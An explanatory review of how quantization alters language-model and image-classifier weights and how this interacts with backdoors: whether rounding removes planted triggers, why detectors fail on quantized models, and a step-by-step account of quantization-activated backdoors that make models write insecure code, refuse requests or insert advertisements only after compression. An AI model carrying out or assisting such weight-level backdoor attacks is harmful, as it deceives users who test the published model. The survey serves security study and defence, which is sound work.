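# Quantization, Numerical Precision and Hidden Behaviour in AI Models

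## How quantization changes a model's weights

Quantization compresses a trained AI model by replacing each number inside it with the nearest value on a short list, so that the number takes fewer bits to store. It is the standard way to run large language models on modest hardware. Quantization slightly changes nearly every number in the model, but the compressed model usually scores close to the original on ordinary tests, and people tend to speak of the two as one model. Researchers have found that these changes can remove a behaviour that somebody planted in the model, leave it in place, or bring out a behaviour that the original did not show. Test results from one numerical form of a model may therefore not hold for another.

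### Weights and number formats

Quantization changes a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. Large models have billions of them. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies these by large tables of weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

Computers normally hold a weight as a floating-point number, the binary cousin of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several exponent bits give a power of two, and the remaining fraction bits give the digits. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced, the formula in *ZipServ* (2026) is

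(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

Bfloat16 stores the weight 0.31 as about 0.31055. The weight equals 1.24 × 2^−2, so its exponent field is 125 and its fraction is 0.24. Bfloat16 has seven fraction bits, enough for 128 different fractions, and the nearest to 0.24 is 31/128. More fraction bits would bring the stored value closer to 0.31, while more exponent bits would only widen the range of sizes the format can express.

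| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Largest value | Next value above 1 | 0.31 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.0000001 | 0.3100000 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 | 0.31006 |
| Bfloat16 (BF16) | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.00781 | 0.31055 |

*Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (Siegert, 2026) puts FP32 at about seven significant decimal digits, FP16 at about three and bfloat16 at two to three. Although bfloat16 is the least precise, it has become the usual format for training. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to its range, which keeps very large values from overflowing and very small ones from rounding to zero. Papers on quantization generally treat both 32-bit and 16-bit formats as full precision and use "quantized" only for eight bits or fewer.

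Storing weights in fewer bits makes a model smaller and faster to run. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, report that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains that a smaller model generates text faster because the processor must read all the weights from memory for each token. Frantar and colleagues cut models of this size to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours of processor time, ran one of them on a single processor, and measured text generation roughly 3.25 to 4.5 times as fast as in FP16.

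### The rounding rule, worked by hand

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes quantization in a way that fits several popular methods. The program splits the weights into blocks and divides every weight in a block by the block's largest absolute value, called its scale, so that all lie between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest value on a fixed list and stores that value's position on the list, along with the block's scale. Multiplying the listed value by the scale gives an approximation of the original weight.

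Suppose a block holds four weights, 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, and each must be stored as a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in four bits. The largest weight is stored as 7, so the step size, the difference in weight between neighbouring whole numbers, is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by the step | Nearest level | Restored weight | Rounding interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | must stay fixed, since it sets the step |
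| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.15 to −0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

The restored block is (0.7, 0.3, −0.1, 0.0). When the model runs, the software typically expands the stored levels back into a 16-bit format and multiplies as before; Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, use 4-bit storage and bfloat16 arithmetic in this way. So the quantized model is the same network with slightly different weights. (The scales take space too. With one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights, a "4-bit" model really uses 4.5 bits per weight.)

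The last column of the table matters most for hidden behaviour. Four-bit rounding turns every value between 0.25 and 0.35 into 0.3, and that range contains about fifty different bfloat16 numbers and about four hundred FP16 numbers. The other weights have their own intervals, and as long as the largest weight doesn't change, each can vary within its interval without changing the quantized block. Across billions of weights, this means that a huge number of different full-precision models produce the same quantized model. These full-precision models may behave differently from one another, and some attacks exploit this.

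How much information rounding removes depends on the step size. If further training moves the second weight from 0.31 to 0.33, 4-bit quantization erases the change because both values round to 0.3. An 8-bit version of the same rule preserves it. The levels then run from −127 to 127 with a step of 0.70 / 127, about 0.0055, so 0.31 rounds to level 56 and 0.33 to level 60, which restore to about 0.309 and 0.331.

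Rounding hides most small changes to a weight, but it magnifies those that cross the boundary between two rounding intervals. A weight of 0.349 rounds to 0.3 and a weight of 0.351 rounds to 0.4, so a shift of 0.002 becomes one of 0.1. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), which covers training directly in a 4-bit format, describes quantized weights that jump back and forth between neighbouring levels while the underlying weights hardly move.

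How a weight is rounded also depends on the other weights in its block. If we add a fifth weight of 14.0 to the block, the 4-bit step rises to 14.0 / 7 = 2.0. The other four weights are all closer to 0 than to 2, so they become zero. Even with eight bits, the step is now 0.11, so 0.31 and 0.33 both round to level 3, and the change between them, which eight bits preserved before we added the fifth weight, is lost. Bit width alone therefore does not determine how finely a given weight is represented. Small blocks limit this loss of precision, because an outlier increases the step size only in its own block.

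Outliers cause serious problems in practice, though in large language models the worst ones are mostly in the activations, the values that pass through the network, rather than in the weights. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on a model with 13 billion weights. It rose from 12.45 in 32-bit form to 19.08 after 8-bit rounding with a single scale per table of numbers. Finer scales, plus 16-bit arithmetic for the few dimensions with outliers, brought it back to 12.45.

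### Families of methods, and who runs them

The rule above is an example of zero-shot quantization, which applies a fixed procedure without optimizing for the particular model. LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 are all zero-shot methods and differ mainly in the values they allow. LLM.int8() uses evenly spaced 8-bit integers, with the exception for outliers just described. FP4 uses 4-bit floating-point numbers. NF4 has 16 levels spaced most closely near zero, where most weights lie, so its rounding intervals are narrow for small weights and wide for large ones.

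Zero-shot methods need little computation, and users commonly run them themselves. A user downloads the full-precision model, and a software library quantizes it during loading. The developer may never see the quantized version.

Optimization-based quantization adjusts the scales or the rounding to reduce the error for a given model. GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, works through the network layer by layer using a small set of sample inputs called calibration data. For each layer, it chooses quantized weights to keep the layer's output on those samples close to the original output. Each time it rounds a group of weights, it adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to offset the error. A weight can therefore end up at a level other than the one nearest its original value. For example, if the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.31 would ordinarily round to 0.3, but if earlier corrections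 raise it to 0.36, it rounds to 0.4.

AWQ also uses calibration data, but to identify the most important weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, found that a small fraction of the weights, about 1% or less, matters far more than the rest, and that these are the weights that multiply the largest inputs. AWQ enlarges them before rounding and shrinks their inputs to match. If the weights in the example are doubled, 0.31 becomes 0.62, rounds to 0.6 and returns as 0.3 when halved, while 0.33 becomes 0.66, rounds to 0.7 and returns as 0.35. Only weights between 0.275 and 0.325 now round to 0.3, so a change that plain 4-bit rounding erased survives at the same bit width. The gain in quality can be large. On a 6.7-billion-parameter model at three bits, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 23.54 with plain rounding and 11.39 with AWQ, compared with 10.86 in FP16.

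The third common group is the k-quants, which are used in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models locally. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each sub-block of 16 or 32 weights, the algorithm tries slightly different scales (and at some bit widths an offset) and refits them to lower the total rounding error, without using calibration data. Every weight in a sub-block affects the scale, so nobody can compute an exact rounding interval for one weight alone. This at first seemed to protect k-quants from attacks that exploit rounding.

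Users can still bring in calibration data through an "importance matrix", which the program uses to identify where rounding errors would do the most harm. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) reports that several low-bit files of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, solved none of 164 coding tasks. Patodiya rebuilt them from the same weights, with the same software and the same mix of bit widths, adding only an importance matrix. At three quantization levels, the score rose to between 76 and 113 tasks. Damage is to be expected at such low bit widths, but the comparison leaves little doubt that two files with the same label can hold very different models.

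Optimization takes more computing time than plain rounding, so one party usually does it once and publishes the result. Most k-quant files come from volunteers and registry operators, such as those of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, rather than from the model's developer or its users. Patodiya found no record of a functional test on the registry pages or in the files examined. There is also no single standard copy of a quantized model. In August 2026, Wang and Buyya (*EvoCache*, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. In 724 of 738 cases where different publishers had quantized the same model with the same configuration, they shared no identical file.

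Some developers quantize their own models. The Apertus project publishes 8-bit and lower versions alongside its bfloat16 models, as *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) documents, and several large models of 2025 and 2026 were first released with 4-bit weights. These developers can test the version that people will use.

### Backdoors, and what rounding can do to them

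A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that stays dormant until a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. When asked questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", a small model gives the right answer, Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. The tampered model does the same unless the question begins with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested.

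Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears. If the model accepts the wrong capital in 97 of 100 questions containing the trigger, the rate is 97%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions the model answers correctly. In the Peru example, a working backdoor has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%, so an owner who tests only ordinary questions does not notice the backdoor.

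Measuring both numbers before and after quantization shows what the conversion did. Real behaviours depend on many weights at once, and nobody can predict the outcome from the step size, but a toy example with one weight shows what can happen. Suppose a backdoor works only because training moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Four-bit rounding turns both values into 0.3, which removes the backdoor. If training had moved the weight to 0.52 instead, it would round to 0.5 and the backdoor would survive. The smaller change would also survive rounding to eight bits.

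Quantization can activate a behaviour that training had suppressed. For example, an unwanted behaviour might appear when a weight is 0.30, and later training might raise the weight to 0.34, just far enough to suppress it. The model then behaves well in tests at full precision, but four-bit rounding returns the weight to 0.30 and the behaviour comes back. An attacker can arrange this on purpose, creating a quantization-activated backdoor that is triggered by the conversion itself and needs no secret phrase from the user. The same thing can happen without anyone intending harm when training has suppressed a behaviour through weight changes smaller than the rounding step.

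## Ordinary backdoors: when quantization removes them and when they survive

In most backdoors, a phrase in a prompt or a mark in an image triggers the planted behaviour, and any effect of quantization is incidental. Several groups have tested whether quantization could still serve as a defence. It is appealing because a user can quantize a suspect model in minutes without knowing the trigger or having clean training data or a trusted copy for comparison. According to *BackdoorLLM* (2024), the hope is that coarser weights will keep the parts of the network that respond to the trigger from activating.

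A defence of this kind has to bring the attack success rate close to zero while keeping the model about as good at its ordinary tasks. It also has to work reliably, because a user who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it worked.

### Four-bit rounding as a defence

*BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, tests whether quantization removes backdoors from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion weights. It covers five kinds of trigger: an odd word, an opening phrase, a statement of the year, any one of these, or all of them together. In one set of models, the trigger caused refusals of harmless requests. Four-bit quantization lowered the average success rate of these backdoors only from 84.1% to 81.5%, and the rate rose for two of the five triggers. In a second set, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the average fell from 96.1%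 to 83.0%. Perplexity hardly changed in either set, so the models remained usable.

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) ran what looks like the same test, using 4-bit quantization as a comparison for their own defence, and got a very different result. Before quantization, their five refusal backdoors on Llama-2-7B-Chat had the same success rates as those in *BackdoorLLM*, to two decimal places, but afterwards the average was 39.5%. For the odd-word trigger, one paper reports 46.1% and the other 97.9%. The models in *CROW* also stayed useful, with their average on MT-Bench, where another AI model marks answers out of ten, going from 4.39 to 4.35.

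Both papers describe the step only as INT4 quantization, a label that covers many procedures. Both groups planted their backdoors with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. It could matter whether the adapter is merged into the model before quantization, so that rounding affects the backdoor, or loaded on top of a quantized model. In the second case, the adapter usually stays in 16-bit or 32-bit form, and rounding affects the original weights but not the backdoor.

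Min and colleagues tested other models too, and their results point in every direction:

| Model | Planted behaviour and trigger | Success rate before | After INT4 | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal, opening phrase | 90.9% | 0.0% | 5.00, 4.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal, odd word | 91.5% | 93.3% | 5.22, 4.87 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal, opening phrase | 92.4% | 57.6% | 5.25, 5.14 |
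| Mistral-7B | Refusal, statement of the year | 58.3% | 94.2% | 5.01, 5.39 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Unwanted line of code, odd word | 63.4% | 33.3% | 3.00, 2.98 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Unwanted line of code, odd word | 73.0% | 73.5% | 3.18, 3.26 |

The first row is the clearest case of what a defender wants, because quantization removes the backdoor and the model loses little. But this backdoor was fragile anyway. Pruning the model or briefly training it on 100 clean examples also cut the backdoor's success rate to about 1%. When the same opening phrase triggered hostile answers instead of refusals in the same model, quantization raised the success rate from 81.7% to 94.7%.

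### Losing the backdoor and the model together

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes a quantization test of backdoored vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt. ShieldGemma 2 and QwenGuard screen images for unsafe content, and a faint pattern in an image makes the backdoored versions classify it as safe. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL answer questions about documents, and the trigger makes the backdoored versions return the attacker's chosen string. The group quantized each model to four and eight bits with the bitsandbytes library and tested it on 50 samples.

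They also measured clean agreement, the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model gives the same output as the untampered model at the same precision. Comparing at equal precision separates the harm done by the tampering from the ordinary effects of rounding. Before quantization, every backdoor worked on all the test inputs and clean agreement was at least 97%.

| Model | Success at 4 bits | Agreement at 4 bits | Success at 8 bits | Agreement at 8 bits |
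|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2, version A | 100% | at least 98% | 100% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2, version B | undefined | 62% | 3% | 89% |
| QwenGuard, version A | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| PaliGemma | 96% | 74% | 0% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 78% | 0% | 2% |

One backdoor in ShieldGemma 2 survived both conversions unchanged. Version B of the same model, which had a different backdoor, classified every ordinary image as safe at four bits, so the trigger had no unsafe verdicts to change. A second version of QwenGuard, not in the table, produced only malformed output at four bits and almost nothing but malformed output at eight.

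Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness, but their figures include an exception. At four bits, version A of QwenGuard lost its backdoor and still agreed with the untampered model on 98% of ordinary inputs. Version B of ShieldGemma 2 came fairly close to the same result at eight bits. Neither finding would help a user much, since the same QwenGuard model was useless at eight bits.

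A success rate of zero can also make rounding seem to have removed more of a backdoor than it did. When Qwen2-VL was quantized to four bits, the model never produced the attacker's string, but the trigger still corrupted every answer. The sample is also small, and 50 failures in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

### Backdoors that stop just short of appearing

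In *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025) measured how often a backdoor succeeds and, when it fails, how close the model comes to the planted behaviour. They trained Llama-2-7B and Code Llama-7B, its counterpart for programming, to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A trigger phrase was meant to make the models add a command that deletes the table. They then loaded each model at full precision, eight bits and four bits, and gave it 1,024 prompts containing the trigger.

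Llama-2's success rates barely changed, at 26%, 28% and 24%. Code Llama's were 79%, 76% and 56%. When its rate dropped at four bits, its SQL improved slightly, with one measure of overlap with the correct query rising from 69.9% to 73.8%. A second round of training on different data showed the same pattern.

Quantization partly removed the backdoor here and kept the model useful, but the details make the result less encouraging. The Code Llama backdoor was only loosely tied to its trigger. In one run, about a third of the prompts without any trigger also produced the delete command at full precision, and about a fifth did so at four bits. A Code Llama model trained only on clean data improved even more at four bits, from 51.2% to 72.0% on the same measure. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the full-precision model had learned the task poorly and that rounding made it more stable. The fall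 in the backdoor's success rate may therefore reflect this model's instability more than a general effect of quantization on backdoors. These backdoors, too, came from LoRA training, and if the adapter stayed separate at loading, as the description suggests, rounding never changed its weights.

The group's measure of near misses uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. In these tests the software always took the likeliest one. Suppose the first token of the delete command has a probability of 0.40 and a harmless token has 0.45. The attack fails, but a slightly different prompt, or a slightly different set of weights, could reverse the order. Hussain and colleagues use the term "lurking trojan" for a backdoor in this state. They measure it with a quantity called the payload signal:

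payload signal = Σ over output steps k, Σ over payload tokens t, of p(t, k)

Here p(t, k) is the probability of token t at step k, and the payload tokens are the two that spell the command DROP. If the model writes the command once with near certainty, each token contributes almost 1 and the signal is about 2. The sum is a rough measure because it covers up to 128 steps. A middling value can occur when the model nearly writes the command once, or when it gives the payload tokens small probabilities at many steps.

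In Llama-2, the signal fell steadily as precision decreased, even though the success rate barely changed. In Code Llama, the average signal and the success rate both fell at four bits, but the median signal rose. The tokens of the delete command therefore had a higher probability than before on a typical prompt, even though fewer answers contained the command. A user who checked only the 4-bit model's success rate would have missed this increase.

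### Why large or redundant changes survive

In the previous section's one-weight examples, a small change vanished and a large one survived. But training usually spreads a backdoor over many weights, and changes too small to survive in any single weight can still survive in the sum.

Suppose the step size is 0.1. A backdoor raises each of N weights by 0.01, and the network adds up their contributions. If the weights lie at random positions within their rounding intervals, each has a one-in-ten chance of crossing into the next interval. The rounded value of a weight that crosses changes by 0.1, and the other rounded values stay the same.

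| Weights changed | Total change at full precision | Typical total change after 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 (nine times in ten) or 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 97 to 103 |

If 10,000 weights change, rounding erases the change in about 9,000 of them and makes it ten times too large in the other 1,000, so the total change stays almost the same. If only one weight changes, rounding usually erases the change. At eight bits, the step in the earlier example was about 0.0055, which is smaller than the change, so every weight moves by at least one level.

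The arithmetic is simpler than in real networks, where the changes differ in size and direction and pass through many layers. Still, it shows why four-bit rounding often fails to remove an ordinary backdoor and why strong training helps the attacker. If the planted answer has a probability of 0.99, rounding has to disturb the model a great deal to change the output, whereas almost any disturbance could change it if the planted answer has a probability of 0.46 and the next most likely answer has 0.45.

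Backdoors that depend on few weights are more vulnerable to quantization. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six such backdoors and found that none worked after 4-bit rounding. However, only three had worked when Tanveer repeated the test on the unrounded models, so the result rests on three cases. The test also did not establish that the rounded models were still useful.

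A backdoor stored in a few weights can survive rounding if the edit changes each weight by several rounding steps. But a very large change can create an outlier, which makes the rounding coarser for the other weights that share its scale. This may be why, unexpectedly, eight-bit quantization did more damage than four-bit in most of Dabholkar and colleagues' models. In bitsandbytes, the 8-bit format uses one scale for a whole row of weights, often thousands of them, while the 4-bit format gives each small block its own, so a single outlier affects far more weights at eight bits. Dabholkar and colleagues trace the failures to the edited weights, because the untampered models worked at both precisions, but they did not test whether outliers were the cause.

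### What rounding does to backdoor detectors

Quantization can also make backdoors harder to detect. In December 2025, Pandey and Ye reported in *Quantization Blindspots* that all five detection methods they tried failed after 8-bit quantization, while the backdoors still worked. They tested two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, and one for GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 categories. A white square in the corner of an image makes the backdoored classifier choose one fixed category. They also tested 4-bit quantization, which they simulated by rounding the weights and then computing with them in 32-bit arithmetic.

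| Dataset and precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Methods that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FP32 | 90.8% | 99.8% | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, INT8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated INT4 | 52.7% | 91.0% | 0 of 5 |
| GTSRB, FP32 | 96.0% | 99.4% | 1 of 5 |
| GTSRB, INT8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | 0 of 5 |
| GTSRB, simulated INT4 | 95.6% | 99.3% | 1 of 5 |

The detection rate fell to zero from only 20% at full precision, or two detections in ten tests, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four methods look for odd clusters or statistical traces in the network's activations, for predictions that stay the same when images are blended, or for neurons that are idle on clean data. With standard settings, they missed the backdoor even at full precision, so their failure at eight bits can't be attributed to quantization.

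The survival of the backdoors at INT8 is also weak evidence, because the conversion probably left nearly all the weights in 32-bit form. Pandey and Ye used a PyTorch function called quantize_dynamic, which by default converts fully connected and recurrent layers but not convolutional ones. Their network, ResNet-18, consists almost entirely of convolutions. Its one fully connected layer holds about 0.05% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 version (5,120 of roughly 11 million) and about 0.2% in the traffic-sign version. The paper doesn't list the converted layers, but accuracy and attack success are identical to one decimal place before and after conversion, which is consistent with most weights being unchanged. The simulated INT4 test is better evidence of survival because it rounded the convolutions too. In that test, the traffic-sign backdoor still had a success rate of 99.3%, which fits the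 finding in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) that standard backdoors appear in both floating-point and quantized models.

Neural Cleanse failed at eight bits because its search could not distinguish the backdoor's category from the others. For each category, the method searches for the smallest alteration that makes the classifier assign every image to that category, and it raises an alarm if one category needs an unusually small alteration. The search relies on gradients, which show how the classifier's output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the alteration for the backdoor's category had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. On the INT8 model, the size was 27.9 for every category.

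Ten identical values suggest that the search was getting no information from the classifier. PyTorch's 8-bit layers generally don't pass gradients back. Without gradients, the search is guided only by its penalty on large alterations, which shrinks all ten in the same way. If rounding had only wiped out the trace of the backdoor, the suspicious category would have moved closer to the others, but the ten values would still have differed a little.

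Pandey and Ye offer another explanation, that 8-bit weights create plateaus and jumps where the search gets stuck. But the search adjusts the image, not the weights, and a network with rounded weights still responds smoothly to changes in its input. Rounding the activations does create jumps, but here it probably affected only the last layer. The simulated INT4 test also counts against their explanation, because Neural Cleanse found the traffic-sign backdoor again with much coarser weights but intact gradients.

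The same problem has misled people who test attacks. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) warned that some networks with one-bit weights seem to resist manipulated inputs only because the attacker's gradients are masked, which gives "a false notion of security".

Lost gradients can't explain why Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 classifier at simulated INT4, because gradients were available there. Quantization had badly damaged that classifier, cutting its accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor when one category stands out as easy to reach, and in a model that gets almost half its images wrong, several others may have become easy to reach too. Pandey and Ye also attribute the miss to the damage. But the experiment used only one model per dataset, so it can't separate the effect of the damage from other differences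 between the two classifiers.

Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantization, but checking only the full-precision model would miss a backdoor that quantization activates. Someone who has only the quantized file can convert the stored levels back into floating-point numbers and search that copy for backdoors. The copy has the same rounded weights but, unlike the quantized file, allows gradients to be computed.

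## Models built to misbehave only after quantization

A model with a quantization-activated backdoor can pass every test of its published weights, because it misbehaves only after quantization. An ordinary backdoor is present in the full-precision model, so thorough testing there has some chance of finding it. Four research groups built image classifiers with quantization-activated backdoors in 2021. Since 2024, others have done the same with language models, which many people download and quantize on their own computers.

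### Backdoors in image classifiers

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong and colleagues trained image classifiers to behave in two ways at once. The floating-point version was meant to label every image correctly, even with a white square in the corner. The quantized version was meant to put any image with the square into a category that the attacker had chosen. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, and measured these attack success rates:

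| Dataset and network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

The count seems to include images that already belong to the chosen category, which make up one in ten CIFAR-10 images. If so, floating-point models with rates of 9% and 11% had practically no backdoor, while the one with a rate of 29% still showed some of the backdoor's effect. For comparison, the group also made 40 classifiers with ordinary backdoors, and quantization changed their success rates by only about 10 percentage points on average.

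In five of the six cases, 8-bit rounding was enough to activate the backdoor, although it changes each weight very little. On CIFAR-10, the 8-bit models still labelled 86% to 91% of ordinary images correctly, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

Some of the group's other models misbehaved after quantization even without the white square in the image. One ResNet18 labelled 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in floating point but 10.0% at eight bits, which is no better than guessing. Another model's accuracy fell from 98.9% to zero on a single category, but it still labelled 92.4% of the other images correctly.

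*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) had described a similar attack a few months earlier. The attack worked with 8-bit quantization and with pruning, which compresses a model by deleting weights that seem unimportant. Pan and colleagues published another version in the same year. All three groups trained the good and bad behaviour together, which caused problems because the two aims require different changes to the same weights.

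Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, first tried joint training too and found that the results varied widely. They point out that Tian and colleagues' attack on a ResNet18 had an average success rate of 88.4% but a standard deviation of 27.8 points, so some runs must have largely failed.

They solved this by splitting the work into two stages. They first planted an ordinary backdoor, which worked both before and after quantization. They then trained the backdoor out of the full-precision model while keeping the quantized weights almost unchanged. The quantized model already has the backdoor by then, so the second stage only has to preserve it.

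After this change, Ma and colleagues measured attack success rates of at least 98.8% in every quantized model, with little variation over ten runs. The attack of Hong and colleagues had failed on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 at eight bits. The new attack succeeded there 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% at full precision, and clean accuracy was 92.6% at both precisions. Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, whose software converts models for phones and small devices. The team confirmed that adjusting the software would not help, because the weakness comes from quantizing trained models in general.

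### Why the quantized model is certain to misbehave

Egashira and colleagues brought the two-stage idea to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (NeurIPS 2024). Their attacker starts from a public model, has enough computing power to train it further, and can study the common quantization methods but not alter them. The attacker uploads the full-precision result to a site such as Hugging Face, where good test scores attract users, and has no influence after that. A user downloads the model, perhaps tests it, and quantizes it on their own machine. The misbehaviour then appears in ordinary use, without any secret phrase.

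The attack has three steps. First, the attacker trains a model that misbehaves both at full precision and after quantization. Second, the attacker works out how far each weight can move and still round to the same quantized value. Any full-precision model whose weights all stay within these intervals turns into the same harmful quantized model. Third, the attacker trains the harmful model to behave well at full precision, moving any weight that leaves its interval back to the edge.

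Suppose the harmful model contains the block from the earlier example, with the weights 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. The attacker leaves 0.70 alone because it sets the step size. The second weight's interval runs from 0.25 to 0.35, so if the training in step three pulls that weight towards 0.38, it stops just short of 0.35. The published block might end up as 0.70, 0.349, −0.06 and −0.04, which could behave quite differently from the original. Both blocks still round to 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.0.

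Zero-shot methods round by a fixed rule, so the user ends up with exactly the quantized model that the attacker made in step one, and step three can't remove its harmful behaviour. This holds only if the user chooses a method that the attacker planned for and any weights that the method leaves unrounded stay unchanged. Egashira and colleagues froze those weights. This simple calculation doesn't cover GPTQ, AWQ or the k-quants.

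An attacker can target several quantization methods at once by keeping each weight inside all of its intervals. In the example, the 8-bit interval around 0.31 runs from about 0.306 to 0.311. Moving the weight within that range changes neither its 8-bit nor its 4-bit rounded value. But the range is only about one eighteenth as wide as the 4-bit interval, so the attacker has much less room to repair the full-precision model.

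The repair may fail. Suppose the harmful behaviour stops only when the second weight rises above 0.40, whatever the values of the other weights. All models that round to this block have a second weight between 0.25 and 0.35, so they all misbehave.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can behave differently even though their weights round to the same values. They move a single weight within the interval that rounds to the same value, which must change any output that depends on that weight. However, the change may be tiny, and the proof doesn't establish that one of the two models is harmful and the other harmless. The only way to learn whether a benign version exists is to try to find one, and Egashira and colleagues found one in each of the attacks they report. The number of weights probably helps, since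 billions of small changes can add up to a large one.

The intervals were essential. When the group repaired a harmful version of StarCoder-1b, a small programming model, the full-precision model wrote secure code at least 53 percentage points more often than any of its quantized versions. When they ran the same repair without the intervals, the gap disappeared, because ordinary training removed the harmful behaviour from the quantized versions too. They also dropped an extra term that Ma and colleagues used in training. This reduced the gap by less than four points and cut the repair time from 41 hours to under an hour and a half, which made experiments with larger models practical.

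### Insecure code, refusals and advertisements

The group's main test used four models that can write programs. In step one, the group trained the models to write Python code with four kinds of security flaw, and in step three, to avoid those flaws. An automatic analyser then checked the code. The table gives the share of answers in which the analyser found no flaw.

| Model | Original, FP32 | Attacked, FP32 | Attacked, INT8 | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
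|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

Each row's attacked results all come from one set of published weights, so a single upload would have affected users of any of the three formats. In three of the four models, the attacked version wrote safer code at full precision than the original, so a user who compared the two on security before downloading would have picked the attacked one.

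General ability changed much less. StarCoder-3b stayed within four points of the original on all four general tests, at every precision. Phi-2 lost more. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell from 51.3% to 48.7% after the attack, and to between 41.5% and 43.6% once quantized. Ordinary quantization may have caused some of that last drop, but the paper has no scores for a quantized copy of the original Phi-2, so its effect can't be separated from the attack's.

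The other two attacks targeted general conversation. One was meant to make the quantized model mention McDonald's in its answers, and the other to make it refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. Egashira and colleagues tried both attacks on Phi-2 and Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, with 1,500 instructions each.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Attacked, FP32 | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
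| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.13% | 36% to 45% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0.13% | 66% to 75% |
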